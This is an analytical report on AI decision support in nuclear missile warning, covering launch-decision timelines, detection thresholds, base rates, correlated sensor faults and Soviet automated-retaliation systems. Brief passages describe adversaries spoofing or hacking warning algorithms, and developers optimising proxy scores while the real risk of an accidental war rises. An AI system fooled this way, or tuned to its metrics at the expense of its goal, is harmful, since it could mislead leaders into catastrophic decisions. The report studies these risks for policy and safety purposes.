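# AI decision support, deterrence and the risk of accidental escalation

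## Deterrence, crisis stability and missile warning

States with nuclear weapons build missile-warning systems so their leaders can learn of an attack before the missiles land. In the United States, the first alert comes from satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Solar glare, the aurora and electronic interference can produce a similar signal, so operators must choose how much evidence the system needs before it reports a launch. If it reports on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. The extra reports go up a chain that ends with a president who may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back.

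Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this balance "a continuing problem". The two US senators had investigated a run of false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which officers evaluated detections of possible threats to North America, and 1,544 routine conferences about other events.

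Better computers have not removed the trade-off between speed and false reports in missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. Under the instruction, the rate of false reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero, and the right rate depends on the warning's purpose. Commanders in a regional war face missiles with short flight times, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous because it may lead to a nuclear launch.

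Armed forces now want artificial intelligence in the missile warning chain, mostly as *AI decision support*, meaning software that detects, sorts, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Its benefits are fairly easy to test. A developer can replay recorded launches and count how many a new program catches, or time how many seconds it saves a crew. No similar test can measure the chance that the program will help start a nuclear war by mistake, because no such war has happened. A team that improves only what it can measure may therefore increase that risk without seeing any sign of it in the results.

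### What the warning protects

*Deterrence* means preventing an adversary's action by making it expect unacceptable costs or failure. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of such costs. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as resting on a credible guarantee that US nuclear forces can strike under any circumstances, including after a surprise attack. This guarantee requires a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the hardest forces to destroy in advance because an attacker has to find them first.

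*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It can be poor even where deterrence has held for decades. Suppose two rivals both prefer peace, but each believes that if war comes, the side that fires first will fare better. A report that the other side is about to attack then becomes a reason to attack. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, recalls the Cold War fear that in an extreme crisis the military would tell a president that national survival depended on pre-emption.

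AI could affect crisis stability without changing the warning system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that software able to locate submarines or mobile launchers reliably would make a state less confident that it could still retaliate, and so raise the incentive to strike early. Many authors discuss such questions under the term "strategic stability", which often covers more than crisis stability. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* uses the term for a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

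Leaders do not always choose escalation, though. It can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental:

- Early in the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime". This was *deliberate* escalation, and many observers took it as a warning to NATO to stay out.
- *Inadvertent* escalation begins with an act that someone intended and an effect that they did not foresee. A state might attack a satellite to weaken an enemy's conventional forces. If the enemy's nuclear warning depends on the same satellite, its leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is on the way.
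- *Accidental* escalation is a step towards war that follows from a technical fault, a false alarm or a misreading, and that no leader would have chosen with correct information. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in US communications equipment made displays show incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The step was small, and officers recognised the data as false within minutes.

### From launch to order

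*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Cortino and Murphy give the Pentagon's list of its five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces (which includes stopping them) and managing them, meaning training, maintenance and readiness. The system must meet two requirements that are in tension, which planners call "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order.

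Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, reconstructs the chain from official documents and interviews with former officials. For a long-range missile coming from Russia it would run roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors almost at once. Ground stations send the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and to the command centre in the Pentagon.
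2. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM give their commanders a first assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way.
3. Officers open an emergency conference call and bring in more senior people as the evidence firms up. If the data pointed to a massive surprise attack they would probably add the president immediately, only minutes after launch.
4. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they will land. The exact time depends on where the missiles started.
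5. The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the options, which come mainly from a book of prepared strike plans. Once the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the call turns into a formal decision conference.
6. The president proves his or her identity with a code and gives the order, and the military transmits it to the launch crews.

The US Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at around 30 minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles launched from submarines near the US coast. It cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

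According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), US land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes from the thirty, along with the ten that pass before radars confirm anything, leaves about thirteen for assessment, briefing and choice. For a submarine-launched missile, subtracting the seven minutes leaves about eight, counted from launch. As Hart and Goldwater pointed out, submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early on, so the pressure to use the system while it still works is greatest when there is least time to decide.

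The United States nevertheless wants its warning confirmed by two kinds of sensor. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the military term for this, "dual phenomenology", as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The two have different causes of false alarms. Glare can look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it gives no radar echo on a ballistic path. In October 1979 a US radar registered a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a missile launch, but the object had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. A single cause that produces the same false alarm in both sensors at once should therefore be much rarer than a cause that affects only one.

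One of this check's two weak points is that the radar evidence comes late. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. In Knight-Boyle's less reassuring account, a president could be told of a possible attack based on the satellite data, and could order a launch before the ground radars provided any evidence. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of alert.

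The other weak point is the handling of data after it leaves the sensors. In June 1980 the satellites and radars were working properly, but the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts had a faulty chip. Officers caught the error partly because the sensors showed no missiles and partly because different command posts were receiving different numbers.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the government plans to do with a warning. *Launch on warning* means launching nuclear forces on sensor evidence of an attack, before enemy warheads land. *Riding out an attack* means retaliating only after they have landed. A government that rides out an attack learns that an alarm was false when no warheads land, but one that launches on warning has only its sensors and the people reading them to catch the error in time.

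The case for launch on warning is that, if a president waits, an attack might destroy the missiles or the means of ordering their use. Davis accepts that retaliation after a first strike might have been less coherent, but reports that it would still have been devastating according to the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s. According to an internal Carter administration critique, also published by the National Security Archive, a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but policy should not require such a quick decision. The United States has kept the options of launching on warning and retaliating after an attack, and analysts still argue over whether it should keep the first.

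### Where AI could enter the chain

Missile detection has long been automated. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, class existing early-warning software as rule-based AI. It uses fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Machine learning would replace or supplement these rules with patterns learned from data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. The software was intended to reduce false tracks, so using AI for detection need not mean more false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the program and on where its users set the threshold.

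Data fusion merges many sensor feeds into one picture. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors, which were previously in separate systems. This lets operators assess threats faster. But a fusion program handles data after it leaves the sensors, as the faulty chip did in 1980. If officers come to look only at the merged picture, they can no longer check it against the separate feeds, the comparison that exposed the 1980 fault.

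Software could also summarise the situation for people who join the call late and know least about it, especially the president. It could go further and predict whether a launch is an attack, a test, or a strike on someone else. Agahi doubts that AI is well suited to predicting intent. Software can recognise a launch from its physical characteristics and by comparing it with past launches. Whether the launch is a genuine threat depends on the political and military context, which the software may lack.

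Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments and re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives, with commanders making the final decision.

All of this is decision support, as distinct from *automated launch*, in which a machine fires the weapons, or orders crews to fire them, once certain conditions hold. Only automated launch could fire a weapon if every person in the chain did nothing. Machines can still do a good deal without automating launch. According to Saltini and colleagues, US systems can generate the coded launch message very quickly once a person has decided, but they do not make the decision. US policy, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

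The word "informing" is the difficult part of that policy. A president who decides alone, using information that software has filtered, merged and summarised, keeps the authority to decide but has little means of checking that information in the time available. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, adds that the software need not be part of the nuclear system. Intelligence tools and language models in neighbouring organisations can shape the assessments that reach nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that AI was involved.

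### What evidence exists

There is no publicly known nuclear crisis in which leaders relied on modern AI. Every conclusion about AI's effect on nuclear risk therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as the false alarms of older warning systems, surveys, simulated crises and the use of AI in conventional war. Much of the US system is classified, so Saltini and colleagues had to infer parts of their account of it from open sources. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation captures all of nuclear command during a real crisis.

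The same shortage affects software that learns from examples. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable points out that there are few nuclear crises to learn from. Developers may have to invent the missing data through simulations and war games, and any mistaken assumption in those could lead to a wrong prediction in a real crisis.

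## Detection thresholds, false alarms and what a system is optimised for

Arguments about AI in missile warning have to rely on theory because there are no real nuclear attacks to test a warning system on. The relevant theory is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to make yes-or-no decisions from ambiguous evidence. Engineers developed it for radar during and after the Second World War, when operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

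*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with an eye test. Pressure inside the eye is usually higher in people with glaucoma. In the paper's illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. The two groups overlap between 10 and 40, and in that range no rule based on pressure alone can avoid mistakes. The doctor has to pick a *detection threshold*, the strength of evidence at which to report the condition. With a threshold of 30, every eye at 30 or above counts as diseased.

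A missile-warning system might score how closely a flash of infrared light resembles a rocket plume, and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The *hit rate* is the share of real attacks that score above the threshold, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because more events of each kind then score above it.

If an engineer plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, the points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the system never reports anything to the corner where it reports everything. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the plot to post-war radar research.

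### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A detection system can catch more attacks in two different ways, but people who argue about AI and false alarms often consider only one.

One way to catch more real cases is to lower the threshold. Swets and colleagues give illustrative numbers for breast X-rays. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 of the cancers but wrongly flag 50 of the healthy women. The X-rays are no more informative than before, so the radiologist finds more cancers only by flagging more healthy women.

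The other is to separate the humps better, which lifts the whole curve. In a study the same authors describe, six general radiologists read 118 X-rays unaided. Months later they reread them with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. For 1,000 patients at a hospital where 32% had cancer, they could have either found 42 more cancers or raised 82 fewer false alarms.

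AI might do the same for missile warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, notes that more accurate software could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But someone still has to choose the threshold for an alarm, and a buyer who cares mostly about sensitivity can set it so low that the new system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms than the old one.

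Developers often compare classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, but this measure hides the choice of threshold. For missile warning, only the far left of the graph matters, where false alarms are extremely rare. The strip with false-alarm rates below 0.5% contributes at most 0.005 to the area, so two classifiers with nearly identical scores could perform very differently in that range. *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends scoring a classifier only over the range of thresholds the decision could require, provided that someone can specify that range.

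### An attack once in a thousand years

The numbers below are invented, but they show why rarity matters so much. Suppose a warning system judges 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. The *base rate*, the proportion of events that are real attacks, is then one in a million. The developers can choose between a strict threshold and a loose one.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
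|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 99.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms a year | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Missed attacks in a million years | 10 | 1 |

With the strict threshold, the system produces about 1,000 false alarms and one real one in 1,000 years. An operator who hears the alarm and knows the system is "99% accurate" might think an attack is nearly certain, when the odds are about a thousand to one against it. The 99% is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the chance that a given alarm is real also depends on the base rate of attacks.

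The loose threshold cuts the share of missed attacks by nine-tenths, which would look very good in an acceptance test. Over a million years, it prevents nine misses and adds four million false alarms. If a mistaken launch is exactly as bad as a missed attack, the change is worthwhile only if fewer than nine of those extra alarms lead to a mistaken launch, a probability below about 1 in 440,000 for each alarm.

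Treating missed attacks and false alarms as equally bad probably biases the choice towards a loose threshold. Warning does not stop the warheads, so a country that misses an attack loses only what it would have done with a few minutes' notice, such as getting bombers off the ground. If it has a second-strike capability, it can still retaliate. A false alarm that leads to a launch starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.

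The best counterargument is that good detection deters attacks, so it is worth more than the table shows. Robert Turner, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, thought that raising the probability of detection from 95% to 99% was unlikely to add much deterrence (*Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, 1969). He reasoned that an attacker willing to accept a 95% chance of detection would most likely go ahead even if detection were certain. This is one analyst's judgement and nobody has measured the effect, but it applies more strongly to an increase from 99% to 99.9%.

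### Where to put the threshold

Signal detection theory also has a rule for the best threshold. Swets and colleagues credit it to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. In simplified form, a system should report an attack when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at least:

*odds against an attack × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack)*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a real attack is than a harmless event to produce evidence of a given strength. In the eye test, the glaucoma hump is about twice as high as the healthy hump at a pressure of 30, so the likelihood ratio there is about 2. The likelihood ratio at a threshold also equals the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold.

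In the invented example, the odds against an attack are about a million to one. If every false alarm were as bad as a missed attack, the system should raise an alarm only when the evidence is at least a million times more likely to appear in an attack than otherwise (a likelihood ratio of a million). Most false alarms do far less harm because people catch them. The average harm from a false alarm is roughly the probability that it causes a mistaken launch, multiplied by the harm from that launch. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a missed attack, the required likelihood ratio is about 1,000 when that probability is 1 in 1,000, and about 1 when it is 1 in a million.

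The formula also reproduces the earlier result. Between the two thresholds in the table, the hit rate rises by 0.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.4, an average slope of 2.25. Loosening the threshold makes sense only when the required ratio is below 2.25, which happens only when fewer than about 1 in 440,000 false alarms end in a launch.

The right threshold depends on the base rate of attacks and on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, and neither of these comes from the sensor. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply signal detection theory to how much evidence scientists should demand, stress that nobody can set a threshold sensibly without information about base rates. A contractor asked only for "the most accurate" warning program doesn't have enough information to build the right one.

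The required ratio also depends on the response the alarm triggers. Turner proposed grading the messages. A low-level warning might only put forces on alert, an intermediate one might send bombers into the air, and only the highest could lead to launch on warning. Each grade would have its own tolerable rate of false warnings. This sensibly resolves part of the dilemma, since a response that is easy to carry out and reverse can justify a loose threshold. It works less well if the adversary can see that response and it looks like preparation for war.

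### The same alarm in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders might reasonably think that the chance of any given event being an attack had risen from one in a million to 1 in 1,000. The strict system is 990 times as likely to sound its alarm for an attack as for a harmless event (99% against 0.1%). An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from 1 to 999 to almost even. The chance that the alarm is real, previously 1 in 1,000, is now about 50%. With the loose threshold, it is about 17%.

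This reasoning is sound if the 1 in 1,000 is right, but that number is a judgement about an adversary's intentions, which satellites do not measure. Suppose the adversary has no plan to attack and the true chance is still one in a million. The alarm is then false about 999 times in 1,000, but leaders who reason correctly from their mistaken belief give it about even odds of being real. If they regard a mistaken launch and a missed attack as equally bad, that belief lowers the likelihood ratio they need before launching from about a million to about 1,000, and the alarm provides a ratio of 990.

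Cold War procedures apparently followed this logic. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) compare intelligence about an adversary's intentions to a prior probability that officers combine with sensor data. They cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who reported that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already count as one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough. Blair also reported that NORAD was so concerned about sabotage that it treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as evidence of attack.

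This matters even in a short crisis. US forces spent 30 days at raised alert levels during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Over 30 days, the strict system in the example would have about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, and the loose system about a one in three chance. Both figures assume that a crisis produces no more ambiguous events than usual, which is optimistic when two militaries are moving forces and watching each other.

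Procedures can loosen at the same time. According to Hayes, the 2011 US instruction on missile warning requires operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

### A second sensor and a shared fault

Adding a second sensor is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, and in theory it works very well. Suppose the strict system gains a second channel with the same error rates and raises an alarm only when both channels agree. If their errors are independent, a harmless event triggers both with probability 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, so false alarms fall from one a year to one in 1,000 years. But both channels must also detect a real attack, so the hit rate drops from 99% to about 98%.

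US doctrine relies on such separation. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the units that run the sensors, calls the infrared satellites and the ground radars "separate and distinct systems". It states that the satellites' output alone cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning.

However, this benefit depends on the two channels' errors being independent. Suppose that in one event in 10,000, a single fault, such as a corrupted data link or a mistake in shared software, makes both channels report an attack. With 1,000 events a year, the fault would produce a joint false alarm once in ten years, 100 times as often as independent errors would. Leaders who believed the channels were independent would think a joint alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, when the true chance would be about 1%.

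Better sensors would hardly help at that point. Halving each channel's own false-alarm rate would cut joint alarms from independent errors from one in 1,000 years to one in 4,000, but the fault the channels share would still cause about one every ten years. A test would probably miss that fault, because a full year of recorded events has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

If one AI model processes both the satellite and radar feeds, their data pass through the same learned parameters before anyone sees an assessment, even though the sensors still work on different physical principles. If the model has learned in training to mistake some unusual pattern for an attack, it can misinterpret both feeds at once. How often that would happen is unknown, and the example shows only that such errors could matter even if they were rare.

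In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin (2025) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI which integrated every warning sensor would almost certainly have reported an attack. Only someone able to look beyond the sensor data could tell that the warning was false. More accurate software would not have helped, because the data accurately depicted an attack.

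The same concern arises about China. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, review Chinese technical papers on using machine learning to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment. This can average out noise, keep the system working when a sensor fails and detect missiles sooner. But under time pressure, officers may rely on one confident assessment instead of two separate confirmations. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot say with much confidence what China requires before a launch.

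They also mention an alternative, which is to use a separate algorithm for each type of sensor. Officers would then still have two assessments to compare. These might not be independent, however, because two algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could both learn the simulation's mistakes.

Combining sensors creates a further problem, which Turner analysed long before machine learning. When several sensors pick up the same event, the software has to recognise that the signals belong together, or one event can look like several. Turner calculated that imperfect matching could push the rate of false warnings far above the rate designers would expect with perfect matching. For an AI model that fuses hundreds of feeds, matching signals correctly may matter as much as the accuracy of any one detector.

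### What an exercise can score

A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal it stands for. Here, the goal is to avoid both a successful surprise attack and a war started by mistake. The argument that optimising proxy metrics could lead developers away from that goal has four premises.

1. Exercises can score hit rates, delays and the speed of decisions. Hayes reports that the US military evaluates regional missile warning against ten measures. The released text blacks them out, but Hayes infers that they concern timing, such as the delay between a sensor's detection and a commander's receipt of the report. An operator's failure to report a qualifying missile counts as "mission failure", whereas a false report calls for a cancellation message.

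2. Nobody can score mistaken wars. Crews can and do count false alarms in peacetime, so the false-alarm rate is not the missing number. The missing number is the probability that a false alarm leads to a launch. To show with 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 440,000, a military would need about 1.3 million false alarms that all ended safely. At five a year, that would take some 270,000 years.

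3. The attacks in the training data have to be simulated, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Real data do exist for single launches, because states test missiles and send up satellites. What is missing is data on how a large attack would look through damaged or jammed sensors.

4. Optimisation favours whatever the score includes. A team that earns credit for shorter delays can get them with faster computers, but also by reporting after fewer seconds of data. With less data per event, the two humps overlap more, so the program has to accept more missed attacks, more false alarms or both. If an exercise scores only hits and seconds, the team will choose false alarms.

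Together, these premises imply that a system's scores could improve while the risk of a mistaken war rises, and that no one could detect the increased risk from the scores. They do not imply that this will happen.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. Turner made a similar point in 1969. Forecasts of political crises can build a track record, because crises short of general war happen often enough to check them. Attack warning can be tested only in limited ways, and analysts must infer from those tests how it would perform in a real attack. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) makes the related argument that another US instruction's methods for estimating the reliability of command procedures and weapons may give commanders false confidence.

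Simulated data also make the hit rate less reliable. If the same simulator generates the training attacks and the test attacks, a score of 99.9% means only that the program recognises that simulator's attacks. Lin observes that users can recognise a machine-learning system's bad outputs only if they have some ground truth to compare them with. No such ground truth exists for a large nuclear attack. The loose threshold in the table is therefore certain to raise false alarms, while the improvement in hits may exist only in the simulation.

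The premise about optimisation is the least secure. It is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out mathematically when it holds. The paper expresses the metric as the goal plus a gap, and examines how the average value of the goal changes among options that score above a cutoff on the metric as that cutoff rises.

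Whether raising a metric keeps improving the goal depends on how common extreme values are. It does if the goal and the gap between metric and goal both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the gap and no correlation between them, each extra point on the metric adds about 0.8 of a point to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, even though the correlation between metric and goal approaches zero among the highest scores.

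Results are worse when extreme gaps between the metric and the goal are much more common than extreme values of the goal, because a very high score then most likely reflects a large gap. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large gaps also tend to occur with low values of the goal, and the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, describes further optimisation in this regime as actively harmful.

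Missile warning resembles the harmful case in one respect. A program that scored very well and then caused a war would have an enormous gap between score and goal, and the gap would coincide with the worst possible outcome. But nobody knows how common such programs are among those a developer might build, and the mathematics cannot determine this. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how often extreme gaps occur in practice. The proxy argument therefore shows that such a failure is possible and why tests would not reveal it, but not how likely it is.

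### Putting false alarms into the objective

Designers can reasonably reply that a system's objective can include the harm done by false alarms. The threshold formula includes it explicitly, and a machine-learning program can be trained with the same penalty. Militaries also know that false alarms and missed attacks do different amounts of harm. Hayes showed that US commanders accept more false reports for regional missiles than for an attack on North America.

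Horowitz adds that militaries want systems that work, test them strictly and have strong reasons to avoid losing control of nuclear weapons. Faster detection can also make a mistake less likely if leaders use the minutes it saves to check the warning. On this view, the proxy argument wrongly assumes that nuclear commands are careless buyers.

The reply defeats the crude version of the argument, in which developers forget about false alarms. But not every buyer will choose the same penalty. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI whose authors, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. Even a careful buyer faces three difficulties.

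First, the designer has to put a number on the penalty for a false alarm. In the invented example, someone who thinks that one false alarm in 100,000 would cause a mistaken launch should keep the strict threshold, while someone who thinks it is one in a million should choose the loose threshold. No available data can settle a tenfold disagreement like this. The probability would also vary with political tension, the launch policy in force and how far operators trust the machine. Turner noted in 1969 that nobody had worked out the value to national leaders of better warning data or more warning time, and a designer needs that value for the other side of the formula.

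Unfamiliar events are another difficulty, because a penalty can only train a program to avoid the kinds of false alarm that appear in its data. Swets and colleagues warn that a statistical rule loses accuracy on cases that differ substantially from those it was built on. Average scores can also conceal weakness on the hardest cases. In one of their studies of breast X-rays, unaided readers scored 0.60 on the 56 most difficult cases, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A false alarm serious enough to reach a president is likely to be unfamiliar, since crews have learned to dismiss the familiar kinds.

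Potential false alarms are easier to identify in older software. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2024) describes the rule-based programs now used in missile warning as predictable and transparent. An engineer can read their rules and consider what besides an attack might satisfy them. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast number of parameters, which people generally cannot translate into rules they understand. Testers must therefore look for its false alarms by trying inputs, and they can try only the ones they think of.

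An adversary could also cause false alarms deliberately, whereas every calculation so far has treated them as accidents with a stable rate. Horowitz warns that rivals or third parties might hack or spoof a warning algorithm. Someone who found a signal that fooled a model shared by both sensor channels could trigger the one-in-10,000 fault at will, and its average rate would no longer predict how often it occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries out of their model and list them as a subject for future work.

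Penalising false alarms more heavily raises a warning system's threshold for reporting an attack. This protects against a faked attack but exposes the country to a disguised one. The less likely the system is to report anything that resembles a harmless event, the more an attacker gains by making a real launch look like one. Designers cannot learn from past events which of the two an enemy will try.

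## Theories of how automation strengthens deterrence and how a rival reacts

Supporters of automation make three claims for it. Software could inform leaders sooner, giving them longer to think. It could guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed them. And it could make a threat believable, because a leader who has handed the decision to a machine can no longer back out. Whether any of this makes war less likely depends partly on how the rival responds.

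### More time to decide

Faster detection could give leaders more time to check a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains why that matters using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Extra minutes make room for System 2 thinking when time pressure would otherwise push people towards System 1.

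Soviet experience gives this some support. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with Cold War planners. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact and that radar confirmed it about 14 minutes before. Because an order took only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, the leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding and still fire in time. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff planner, said that modern warning and missiles ready in seconds gave a whole group of decision-makers time to gather, whereas earlier there might have been only a minute or two. Much of that time came from sending and carrying out the launch order faster, which does not require anyone to judge the evidence faster.

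Leaders are not guaranteed to spend the minutes that automation saves on thinking, and a rival can take those minutes away by deploying faster weapons. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes a RAND engineer who thought that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Against such a weapon, better software may restore only part of the time that leaders had before.

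How leaders use the extra time also depends on how far they trust the software. Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first users trust it too much, and may accept a false alarm they should have checked. Disappointment then makes them trust it too little, so they may ignore accurate software that could have exposed a false alarm. Their trust comes to match the technology's accuracy only with experience. In missile warning, that last stage could take a very long time to reach, because no one gets experience of real attacks.

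### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

An attacker might hope to avoid retaliation by killing the enemy's leaders before they can order it, which strategists call *decapitation*. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear this in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Decapitation gains the attacker much less if retaliation will follow even when the leaders are dead.

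Assured retaliation could also give the leader who has it less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, mainly because well-informed leaders did not believe that their forces and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, gave Thompson (2009) a related defence in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

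Yarynich was talking about *Perimeter*, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to order a nuclear strike after the loss of its leadership. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with US officials who confirmed key details:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can now act without further orders.
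2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets take off from those sites. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which can launch without any action by their crews.

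The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. A command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked the two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

Witnesses disagree about whether a person had to act between the second step and the third. In Blair's account, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter semi-autonomous because it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

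Korobushin went further in December 1992. He told Hines and colleagues that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button, although it would be switched on only in a crisis. Four days later Danilevich told the same researchers that the General Staff had rejected automatic launch because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. In September 1993 Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had described the trigger as working in his own interview.

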